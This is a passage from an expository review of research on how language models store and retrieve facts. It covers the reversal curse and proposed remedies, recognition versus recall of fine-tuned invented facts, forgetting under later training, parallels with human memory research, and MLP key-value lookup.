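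Real models multiply several matrices together instead of keeping a separate number for every pair of words, so an adjustment for one pair can affect others, and many different weights would fit the same training sentences. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model whose table is the product of two matrices. It uses an earlier result that training pushes such a model towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

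Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and we train a model only on who each woman's husband is. The proof by Ma and colleagues then leads to the following table, with values multiplied by 12 here to avoid fractions.

| Word to predict | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Carol" | Reads "Bob" | Reads "Dan" | Reads "husband" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
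| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To answer a question, the model adds the column for the name to the column for the relation. For "Alice" and "husband", Bob gets 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else gets −3, so the model answers correctly.

In the theorem, "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband", so for the reversed question the model subtracts the last column instead of adding it. For "Bob" and "wife", Alice and Carol both get 2, and Bob and Dan both get −2. These scores narrow the answer to the women but don't separate Alice from Carol. To rank Alice higher, the model would need a higher number for Alice than for Carol in Bob's column. That number is in the upper-right block, which stays at zero.

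The table shows who is married to whom, because the highest number in Bob's row is under Alice. But the model reads down columns, and Bob's column is empty. So one could say that the table has no entry for the reversed question, or that it has one the model cannot find by reading down Bob's column.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Ma and colleagues give each name a vector that has nothing in common with any other name's. They fix the model's attention so the name and the relation always count equally. They require at least two pairs and enough width in the model's internal matrices. They also assume that the minimisation problem has a single solution, and that training takes small steps and gets the loss below 1. Even then, the theorem only describes what the weights approach in the long run. A real language model has many layers, learns where to direct its attention, and often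 splits a name into several tokens. The theorem therefore shows one way the curse can arise, but does not prove that it arises this way in large models.

### Adding sentences that seem to say nothing

The same theory suggests a remedy. Ma and colleagues add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences change which table has the smallest norm, even though they contain no information about who married whom.

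The part of the table that concerns Alice and Bob shows why. Let the rows stand for predicting Alice and Bob, and the columns for reading Alice and Bob:

| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts Alice | p | g |
| Predicts Bob | q | s |

The reversed question depends on g. For a matrix of this size,

nuclear norm = √(p² + g² + q² + s² + 2·|p·s − g·q|)

Training on the forward fact requires q to be large, say 1. If p and s are zero, the norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is zero. The identity sentences make p and s equal to 1 as well. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, when g is zero, but only 2 when g is 1, so filling in the reverse entry now gives a smaller norm than leaving it empty. Ma and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, the full model then ranks the right answer to every reversed question first. A simulation with ten pairs gave the same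 result.

The remedy was less successful in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 couples, made by randomly pairing ordinary first names. When the training data included sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. Asked for the wife of Bob, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. For the wives, they then replaced these sentences with ones like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and they repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50%.

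The new sentence is still true whoever Alice's husband is. But it has the model answer "Alice" to a question about someone's wife, and only the husband's name is missing. If the model treats "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as interchangeable, it has the answer. Ma and colleagues prove that their version of the task is equivalent to this sort of inference, where a model learns that two things share one property and concludes that they share another.

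Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that a model learns to answer the reversed question only if training requires it to predict the source. The remedy doesn't refute this argument, because Alice is the source in these sentences and the model has to predict her name.

The 50% accuracy also depended heavily on the setup. It rose to almost 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, and fell to 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12 to 55% across the values that Ma and colleagues tried for weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. They used the best value in their main experiments.

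### When the names are in the prompt

Models reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in the prompt. If a question gives the description, the model can find that description in the prompt and pick out the name next to it. It cannot do this with a sentence it read only in training, so its success in context does not show that its weights store the fact in a form it could use to answer the reversed question.

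A prompt that contains the candidate answers but not the fact is more informative. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six small chat models on the invented celebrities and asked about them in free text and in four-option multiple choice. The ranges below cover all six models, and guessing would score 25% in the last column.

| Order in training | The question gives | Free text | Multiple choice |
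| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name, then description | the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description, then name | the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The free-text score is the share of words from the right answer that appear in the model's response, so a few shared words can account for the low scores above zero.

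In the second row, the models almost always fail in free text but do well when given the options. Even after a correction for guessing, their accuracy on these reversed questions was 53 to 71%. The table of couples above illustrates a possible explanation. When the prompt lists "Alice" and "Carol" as options, the model can use their columns, which contain the husbands, and check which one fits the question about Bob. In free text, nothing prompts the model to use Alice's column.

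The unequal-access view predicts this result, because a model given a list of options doesn't have to search through all the people in its training data. The separate-entries view is also compatible with it, because the model needs only the forward entry to answer the question. But the result is evidence against the stronger claim that training in one direction gives a model nothing it can use to answer reversed questions.

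The third row is harder to explain. These models could produce the right name from a description 85 to 94% of the time, yet did no better than chance when they had to pick the same name from a list. Under the simple form of the unequal-access view, recognising an answer should be at least as easy as recalling it, so this result is a clear counterexample. It also makes it unlikely that the models in the second row merely chose the name that had often appeared near the description, because then the order of the training sentence would not matter.

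Lin and colleagues propose that when a question contains names, language models are biased towards recalling facts from those names, even when the description would be a better starting point. This recall fails if the training text put the description before the name.

To test this, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. In the condition shown in the third row, the models began the fact with a name 71 to 89% of the time. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although its training text had named Uriah Hawthorne. Measurements in the middle and later layers of two Llama-2 models also indicated that names influenced the answer more than descriptions did. The written facts may not show how a model usually reaches its answer, but they are consistent with these measurements.

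The bias was hard to remove. Lin and colleagues trained the models for 20 passes through the data instead of three, and the multiple-choice scores stayed near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people to the training text improved the models' scores on questions about those people, but not on questions about the original ones.

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero scores that Lampinen and colleagues found when they ranked four names by probability, but two differences between the tests may explain this. Lampinen and colleagues did not show their model the options, so it could not start from the names. Their model also gave higher probabilities to names that had followed a description in training, and the wrong options could include such names. Lin and colleagues took all four options from the same group, so no option had this advantage.

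### Remedies compared

The most direct remedy is to add the reversed sentences to the training text. When Lampinen and colleagues added a model's own rephrasings and reversals, accuracy on the celebrity reversals came close to what the model achieved in context. But someone has to reverse every fact that might matter, and training on some reversed facts does not seem to teach the model to reverse others. *The Reversal Curse* presented some celebrities in both orders, and this did not help the model reverse the rest. Ma and colleagues also warn that large changes to the training data can make a model worse overall.

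Another approach is to train a masked diffusion model, which learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides. To write, it starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. If training hides "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model has to predict Alice from Bob, which an ordinary language model never does with that sentence.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that this apparent solution is missing a step. Learning to fill the blank before "Bob" in training need not help the model fill the blank after "Bob" in the reversed question, "Bob's wife is …".

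The paper's explanation separates what the model stores from how it gets to it. In a one-layer model, the word B at position j adds

α(i, j) · Y(A, B)

to the score for predicting A at position i. Y(A, B) is the number in the table for reading B and predicting A. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much the model uses of it. In many current models, the position of a word affects only the attention weight. Training on one order therefore raises a number that the other order can also use, as long as the model still pays enough attention to "Bob" when he comes first.

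To test this, the researchers changed only how small one-layer models keep track of position. All of them learned the trained direction almost perfectly. With sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% for a method that mixes position into what the model stores about a word. RoPE, which the large diffusion models below use, affects only attention and reached 43.1%. ALiBi, which affects attention in a simpler way, reached 99.8%. An ordinary one-layer language model scored zero. These results support the explanation, because the change from RoPE to ALiBi altered only access and raised accuracy from 43% to almost 100%.

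The researchers also fine-tuned two large diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on facts stated in one order and compared them with the three ordinary models described earlier. T-REx is a set of facts about named people, places and things.

| Training facts | Diffusion models, reversed questions | Ordinary models, reversed questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent, then child | 48.3% and 50.0% | 0.5–15.9% |
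| Child, then parent | 43.7% and 54.0% | 1.0–6.9% |
| T-REx | 81.5% and 35.0% | 0–2.8% |

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) judge the same two models less favourably in *DiffER*, concluding that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on sentences such as "A's parent is B" and then on questions in the same direction. It scored 92.0% on "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7% on "Who is B's child?". Both papers find that LLaDA answers a little under half of such reversed questions, but Dream answered only about 21% of them in *DiffER*, against 50 to 54% in the other paper.

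More worryingly, *DiffER* also reports that after training on "A's CEO is B", LLaDA correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions that went from the CEO to the company. The paper attributes this to an imbalance in the data, but the training method may also have contributed. The second stage of training, which went through the data 50 times, hid only the answers and left the questions visible. Like ordinary training, that stage trains the model to predict B from A but never A from B. LLaDA may also have already known some of the celebrities' families, in which case the parent–child scores overstate how well it reverses new facts. But the ordinary models had probably read about the same celebrities, and they did far worse.

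Some of LLaDA's failures have little to do with direction. When the question was "Whose child is A?", which still goes from the child to the parent, its score fell from 92.0% to 24.5%, lower than its score on "Who is B's child?". A reversed question usually changes the wording as well as the direction, and here the change in wording alone was enough to make the model fail most of the time. The models also garbled long names, for example turning "Schermerhorn" into "Bhermerhorn".

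He and colleagues tried to fix these problems by hiding whole names at once, adding some facts in both directions, and training the model to name the inverse relation. The improvement was small, although they describe it as substantial. The score on "Who is B's child?" rose from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the scores for naming a company from its CEO rose from about 0.3% to just under 3%.

Adding facts in both directions was the least effective part for the question "Who is B's child?". It covered 200 of the 1,513 parent–child pairs and raised the score by one point. If the test included all the pairs, as it seems to have done, learning those 200 reversals alone should have raised the score by about seven points.

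Among these remedies, only training on reversed text brings a large language model close to perfect scores, and it works because the model no longer needs to reverse the fact itself. The identity bridge and masked diffusion can each get a model to answer roughly half of the reversed questions about families, but only under favorable conditions. We cannot tell from a high score whether a repaired model stores one fact that it can recall in both directions or a separate fact for each direction.

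### When a model should not reverse

Some sentences of the form "A is B" cannot validly be reversed, and a model is right not to reverse them. "Alice is a doctor" does not imply that a given doctor is Alice, and "all whales are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are whales.

Reversing other sentences requires changing the relation too. Lampinen and colleagues trained a model on comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They had it choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". A model that had only learned to swap the names would choose the second, which contradicts the training text. Having that text in context helped here too, though less than with the celebrities.

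Tom Cruise has one mother, but a mother can have several children, so the reversed question "Who is her child?" may have several right answers. *The Reversal Curse* therefore asked each question ten times, in case GPT-4 named a sibling first. Having siblings also affects the identity bridge. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is true of any monogamous couple, but "the child of Alice's mother is Alice" is misleading if Alice has siblings.

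Remedies that make reversal easier could therefore also make models reverse facts that aren't true in reverse. In the one-layer diffusion model, training strengthens the link from B to A whenever the two appear together, whether or not the relation between them has an inverse. The model with ALiBi reversed 99.8% of its pairs, but these were meaningless pairs of letters, and it would presumably have reversed "whales are mammals" just as readily. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover how a model learns what the inverse of a relation is, or when reversal does harm. A test for excessive reversal would have to include facts that a model should not reverse.

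## Whether recognising a fact is learned separately from recalling it

A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" learns to produce "Bob" when asked who Alice's husband is. It isn't obvious that the model should also learn to say "yes" when asked whether Bob is her husband, because the sentence contains no question or verdict. Davidson and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts as plain statements, then separately tracking their ability to answer in free text (generation) and to judge a proposed answer (verification).

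### Learning an invented cure

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of the medical facts is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training text stated each fact in ten paraphrased sentences, for a total of 1,500. They fine-tuned eight open models on it, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After every pass through the text, they asked each model to name the cure in free text, and separately showed it the answer "Hoibalbali" and asked whether it was correct. The training text contained neither kind of question. Both of the paper's sample sentences mention the disease before the cure, which is the order the free-text question needs, so the reversal curse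 should not affect that example.

The score for generation is the average probability of the right answer y*, given the thing asked about (x) and the relation (r):

U_G = average of P(y* | x, r)

For verification, the researchers use the score U_V given earlier, with half of the proposed answers wrong, which makes it balanced accuracy. That score describes a user who brings a proposed answer from elsewhere. When a model checks its own answers, the share of wrong proposals is whatever the generator gets wrong, so the score becomes

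U_SV = U_G · P(accept | right answer) + (1 − U_G) · P(reject | wrong answer)

and the advantage of checking over generating is Δ = U_SV − U_G. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, U_SV is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82 and Δ is 0.22. But Δ includes no correction for guessing. A model that gets 30% right and then rejects every answer scores 0.7 on U_SV and 0.4 on Δ without having checked anything.

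The researchers asked about each proposed answer twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect. This guards against acceptance bias, because a model that always replies "True" gets half of the verdicts wrong. Their false claims are a weaker control. They pair an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria, because a claim that an invented drug cures another invented disease can't be shown to be false. But a model can reject the malaria claim from what it already knows about malaria. It might also accept Hoibalbali as the cure for Axzazari only because it has learned that one is a drug and the other a disease. A harder test would propose a cure that the model had learned for a different invented disease.

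### Recognition comes first

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while generation was still close to zero, so guessing cannot explain the difference. The larger models closed the gap sooner, and the smallest Phi-4 model never closed it. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, can fall steadily while the gap opens and closes, so a developer who watches only the loss will not notice the gap.

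The models learned to answer two kinds of question from text that contained only statements, which counts against the idea that each question format needs its own training. Someone could still argue that each statement creates two entries, one faster than the other, but they would have to explain why a statement creates an entry for a yes/no question at all.

The unequal-access view predicts that a model will recognise a fact before it can recall it, and a calculation shows how one stored association could produce this order. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cures and the model starts with no preference among them. Training then makes Hoibalbali 50 times as probable as any other cure. If the model has to choose between Hoibalbali and one other cure, it picks Hoibalbali with a probability of 50/51, or 98%. In free text, where all 999 other cures are possible answers, the probability is 50/(50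 + 999), or just under 5%. To reach 90% in free text, training would have to make Hoibalbali about 9,000 times as probable as each of the others. As the association strengthens, the model would therefore recognise the cure reliably long before it could recall it reliably.

An experiment with models that are now several generations old shows the same effect without asking them for verdicts. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. To test recognition, he compared the probabilities a model gave to a studied sentence and a new one. Almost all the models were highly accurate after a single exposure, even when the two sentences differed by only one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". To test recall, he gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and had it complete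 the rest. After one exposure, none of the models came close to perfect recall, and most needed three exposures.

Orhan took both scores from the same next-word probabilities, so a model can score higher on recognition than on recall without a separate mechanism for checking facts. Davidson and colleagues' models may still have had one. They had to state a verdict in words, which is a different computation from assigning a probability to a sentence.

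The variety of training examples matters as well as the amount of exposure. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained repeatedly on the same statement could often state the fact but not draw the conclusion. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the grader gave credit for merely stating the fact. For models trained on 24 varied examples per fact, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

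More repetition did not consistently help the models apply the facts. But when O'Neill and colleagues trained a model only to recall or rephrase the fact, using varied prompts, the difference shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of the prompts applied the fact to a new case. Practice in recalling the fact should not have helped so much if recalling and using it relied on unrelated entries.

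### What later training takes away

Davidson and colleagues next trained their models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and then levelled off. It stayed higher in the larger models and in those first trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation fell, and kept rising after verification had levelled off.

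In the calculation above, if later training reduces Hoibalbali's advantage from 9,000 to 50, its probability in free text falls from 90% to 5%, but it is still chosen over a single rival 98% of the time. One weakened association is therefore enough to explain the result. The separate-entries view can also explain it if unrelated sentences disturb the entry for producing an answer more than the entry for judging one, so this experiment does not show which view is correct.

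Orhan had found the same pattern in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its recall of the studied sentences dropped sharply within about ten training updates on news text, while recognition held up much better. The contrast was clearest for strings of random words. After about ten updates, the model's recall of these strings was at chance, but it could still tell them from random strings it had not studied. How well recognition held up depended on the wrong alternatives, however. The model became much worse at telling the studied strings from ordinary sentences, because training on news made all ordinary sentences more probable.

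O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model retains anything of a fact it can no longer answer questions about. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one after another and tracked the probability it gave to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about an earlier fact, a median of 69% of the sentence's original gain in log-probability remained. This rules out complete erasure in most of these cases, but it doesn't show that the model still linked a metal to its melting point, since part of the gain could come from learning the sentence's wording.

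The form of the later training also made a large difference. When O'Neill and colleagues taught ten later facts as repeated statements, the model answered only 8 to 9% of questions about the earlier fact. When they taught the later facts through varied examples, it answered 44 to 48%. How they taught the earlier fact had no clear effect. Repetitive training may change how a model responds to questions in general, though it might simply overwrite more of what the model learned earlier.

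*Knowing but Not Saying* also compares whole benchmarks. It found that fine-tuning hurt free-text answers but not multiple-choice ones. The paper warns that its free-text and multiple-choice benchmarks cover different facts, so the scores don't establish that the model still recognised the answers it could no longer produce.

### When the answer changes

In the last experiment with the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training the models on only the new version. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to judge the answers, however, they still accepted the old answer as well as the new one, which is the "multi-verse" state mentioned earlier.

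This result is the hardest of the three to explain with a simple single store. If a model kept only one answer per question, the new cure would replace the old one, and the model would reject the old one. The result is easier to explain if the model stores associations of different strengths. Suppose the new cure is 9,000 times as probable as any ordinary candidate and the old one is still 50 times as probable. The model will then produce the new cure about 90% of the time and the old one about 0.5% of the time, but both are far more probable than an ordinary candidate.

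Training should also affect the two tasks differently because answers compete for probability in free text but not in verdicts, as with the primes below 10. A "yes" to the new cure doesn't lower the probability of a "yes" to the old one, and the training data contained no statement that the old answer was false. Davidson and colleagues make this last point and call the result unsurprising from the standpoint of optimisation. In some cases, accepting both answers may not be a mistake. A disease can have two cures, and a person who had read that Hoibalbali cures Axzazari, and later that another drug does, could reasonably believe both.

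The separate-entries view explains why the old verdict survives, since training on statements might not change the entry for verdicts. But then the models should not have learned to accept the new answer. The view fits both observations only if the training can add to the entry for verdicts without removing anything from it.

Three changes would make the experiment more decisive. The researchers could use only relations that have a single answer at a time, such as a country's current president. They could include a third invented answer, like the Cavern Club in the earlier example, because the control with real diseases does not show that the model would reject such an answer. They could also add sentences that explicitly withdraw the old answer. If a model stopped producing the old answer after reading these sentences but still accepted it in verdicts, it would be much harder to defend the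 claim that recognition and recall share a single store.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same state in two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American song chart. They asked the models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. Some false claims named a random song from the top ten, and others named the song that had held the same rank one to five weeks earlier or later. The models' odds of correctly rejecting a false claim were roughly 40% lower when the song came from a neighbouring week than when it was chosen at random. The effect was largest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks.

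These errors may have less to do with outdated answers than the paper suggests. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the following week's song about as often as a past week's, even though the following week's song was not yet outdated. GPT 5.4 did accept songs from past weeks more often. A song that ranks third next week is often near third place this week too, so the false claim is almost true, and a model that has learned the chart only roughly will have trouble rejecting it.

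### Basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies can control how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used press coverage as a stand-in. They tested the models on three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index (heavily covered), scores of NBA basketball games (less so) and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers (hardly at all). With the oldest and least covered facts, the models could neither generate nor verify the answer. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify answers they often failed to generate, and with the most coverage they did well at both. They never did well at both for the lottery numbers.

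In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 game, and Alice is right. On games from that period, GPT 5.4 generated the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice and Bob ask the model about each score separately, there are four possible outcomes.

| Alice's score (true) | Bob's score (false) | Probability | Result |
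| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | Alice wins |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% | Bob wins |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% | Undecided |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | Undecided |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two verdicts are independent, meaning that whether the model accepts the true score of a game has no bearing on whether it rejects the false one. That is unlikely, because a model that remembers a game well should get both right. The assumption matters little for Alice. The success rates in that case are 80% and 88%, so both verdicts must be right between 68% and 80% of the time. Bob's chances are less certain and could be anywhere from zero to 12%.

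The paper compares asking for the score directly to a coin flip, but a wrong score from GPT 5.4 will rarely be Bob's, so it usually leaves the dispute open instead of settling it in his favour. The advantage of verification is that it settles about 70% of disputes correctly instead of about 50%. Part of this advantage may come from incomplete knowledge. The researchers made the false scores by changing the true ones by one to ten points, and a model that remembers only which team won could reject some of them.

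Correcting for guessing removes most of the advantage, averaged over the three subjects. The last column of the next table makes this correction by subtracting the rate at which a model accepted false claims from the rate at which it accepted true ones. If a model knows some of the facts and guesses at the rest, the difference equals the share it knows, no matter how often it guesses "yes".

| Model | Generates the answer | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Verifies, corrected for guessing |
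| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

For GPT 5.4, the paper reports a gap of 28 points, which is the uncorrected verification score minus the generation score. Correcting the verification score reduces the gap to one point. For the basketball games in the example, however, the corrected verification score is 68% and the generation score is 50%, so corrected verification must score lower than generation on some of the other facts. The choice of false claims may explain this, since the false share prices were within 2% of the true ones and the false lottery draws kept three of the five main numbers.

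The correction also changes the paper's findings on distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In both families the raw gap widened as the models got smaller, from 28 to 39 points for GPT 5.4 and from 18 to 31 for Gemini 3. Some widening is inevitable on this measure, because when a model loses a fact, its generation score for that fact drops to zero but its verification score drops only to the level of guessing. The corrected figures show no such trend in favour of verification. Distillation did make the Gemini models more likely to accept claims. The largest was about as good at rejecting false claims as at accepting true ones, while the smallest accepted 78% of true claims and rejected only 56% of false ones.

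Willingness to answer explains another part of the raw gap. GPT 5.4 Nano declined to answer most of the generation questions about less covered facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often on harder subjects. None of the models ever declined to give a verdict, even with little to base it on. In two replies about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro based its verdict on a guess about the test rather than a memory of the draw. It reasoned in one reply that the numbers in such prompts usually match the record, and in the other that someone had probably made the numbers up to test it.

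When the researchers raised the reasoning setting from low to medium, no model's generation score changed by more than about one point. The GPT models mainly became more likely to accept claims, both true and false. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true claims, up from 71%, but rejected 43% of false claims, down from 54%.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They compared reasoning with no reasoning, so most of the benefit may come from the first small amount. The facts they tested were also easier to reach through related facts. A model recalling where Oasis first played can list clubs in Manchester, but it has no comparable way to reach a set of lottery numbers.

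The same study supports the idea that recalling a fact takes more exposure than passing easier tests of memory. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages when given the preceding text, nearly as many as from popular pages (99.5%). But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, although nearly all the models did worse on them in free text. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. However, as with the invented celebrities, when the right name is among the options, a model may need only the direction it learned, so the result doesn't show that the models have stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

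Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their invented facts were stated outright in short sentences, which rarely happens in real text, and the models learned them in fine-tuning instead of pre-training. The study covers only facts that take a single step to recall. They also cite earlier work that found no gap between recognition and recall on a well-known set of factual questions, and suggest that those facts had appeared often enough in the model's training for it to learn to do both.

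### The same dispute about people

People usually recognise more than they can recall, and psychologists have explained this in two ways. The first is that both tasks draw on the same memory trace but make different demands on it. An early version divided recall into a search for candidates and a decision about which is right. Recognition skips the search, so it can go wrong in fewer ways. But if recall included the same decision, people would recognise every word they could recall, and Tulving and others found that they sometimes don't. *Search of Associative Memory* (Raaijmakers and Shiffrin, 1981) sets out a later theory of this kind as a quantitative model, in which cues draw items at random from one network of associations. Whether a person retrieves a word then depends on the cues available.

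The other explanation is that recognition can use a process that recall cannot. Dual-process theories distinguish recollection, which retrieves details of an earlier encounter, from familiarity, which is only the sense of having encountered something before. *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* retells the psychologist George Mandler's example of a man on a bus whose face seems familiar, though the observer can't work out that he is the butcher from the local supermarket. Familiarity lets the observer recognise the face without recalling who the man is.

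Single-process theories treat recognition and recall as weaker and stronger forms of one signal. In many experiments, people say whether they "remember" studying an item or just "know" that they did. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* explains that a single scale of memory strength can account for both answers if people require a stronger signal to say "remember". The exposure thresholds for models are similar, because a model's exposure to a fact reaches the lower threshold before the higher one.

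Some results are hard to explain with a single scale of memory strength. People remember words better when they say them aloud while studying. If speaking only made memories stronger, it should produce more strong memories as well as more weak ones. *Familiarity, but not Recollection, Supports the Between-Subject Production Effect in Recognition Memory* found both increases when the same people said some words aloud and not others. When one group said the words aloud and another did not, speaking increased only the weak, familiarity-based memories.

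Brain surgery provides more direct evidence. *Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted* describes patients with epilepsy who had impaired recollection but intact familiarity after a standard operation on the temporal lobe. One patient, NB, had a different area removed and showed the opposite pattern. This double dissociation is hard to explain if recollection and familiarity differ only in strength, though the evidence for the second pattern comes from one patient. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* notes that the dispute has been hard to settle with behavioural experiments alone.

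For language models, the debate about human memory is mainly a warning about inference. Either a single memory trace or two separate processes could make recognition easier than recall, so a recognition advantage in a model does not show how the model stores facts. Recognition also survives later training better than recall does, but a single weakening trace would produce the same result. Stronger evidence for separate processes would be one kind of training that damages recall but spares recognition, and another that does the reverse.

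Lin and colleagues' models could name an invented composer in free text but did no better than chance when picking the name from a list. This comes close to supplying the missing half of the evidence, recall without recognition. But the experiment changed the cues in the question, and the names in the list seemed to mislead the models. Tulving's explanation, that recall can beat recognition when it has better cues, fits this result without assuming a second memory store.

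The human findings do not justify attributing familiarity to a model or expecting it to have counterparts of the brain areas involved. The tasks also differ, since psychologists usually ask whether a word was on a list the person had studied, while Davidson and colleagues asked whether a claim was true. Someone can find a man familiar without having an opinion on whether he is a butcher. However, researchers can make as many copies of a model as they like, alter a different part of each, and ask them all the same questions, whereas patients like NB are very rare.

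## Whether different questions reach the same stored fact

A model's scores rarely show how many entries it has for a fact, because a single entry that varies in strength can produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers as two separate entries. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the computation that produces each answer. Much of this work builds on a proposal about how models look up facts.

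### Looking up a fact from one end

Mor Geva and colleagues made this proposal, that MLP blocks work as key–value memories, in 2021. At each token, the model's state is a long list of numbers, x. Leaving out minor terms, an MLP block computes

MLP(x) = a(x · k₁) v₁ + a(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each k is a key and each v is its value. The product x · k measures how well the current state matches the key, and the function a shrinks weak matches to almost nothing. In the Oasis example, k₁ matches "Oasis" together with "first gig", and v₁ makes "Boardwalk" a more likely answer.

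The block compares its input only with keys, not with values. When a user asks which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the block doesn't compare the question with v₁, even though v₁ is still in the weights. Similarly, a printed phone book is sorted by name, so finding a name from a number means reading every line.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, summarise two later studies that fit this picture. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the beginnings of factual sentences and added random noise to the subject, so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the model's original state in one place at a time and measured

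effect = P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)

MLP blocks in the early and middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject. In 2023, Geva and colleagues described recall as three steps. The model first adds related attributes to its representation of the subject, then moves information about the relation and the subject to the end of the prompt, and then extracts the attribute that answers the question.

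On this account, a question makes the model gather what it associates with the thing the question names, such as Oasis or the Boardwalk. A question about the Boardwalk will bring up "Oasis" only if the model learned in training to associate the Boardwalk with the band. A list of options that includes Oasis lets the model start from the band, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found reversed questions no harder than direct ones in multiple choice. The result held when they included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

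We can't tell from one-way lookup how many entries a model has. A model that answers in both directions could have a second key for the Boardwalk, or it could have learned to work around the one-way limitation.

### What models store once they can reverse facts

Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by training models to overcome the reversal curse and then examining their internals. They compared three training objectives. The first, standard next-token prediction, was the baseline. In the second, masked language modelling, the model fills in a blank using the words on both sides. In the third, an ordinary next-token predictor reads a copy of the fact with some tokens blanked out, followed by the full fact. If the fact is "A > B" and the copy is "_ > B", the model has to infer A from B to predict the full fact.

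The researchers presented most facts in both directions during training to teach the models that the relations were reversible. They then tested the models on facts that had appeared only in the forward direction.

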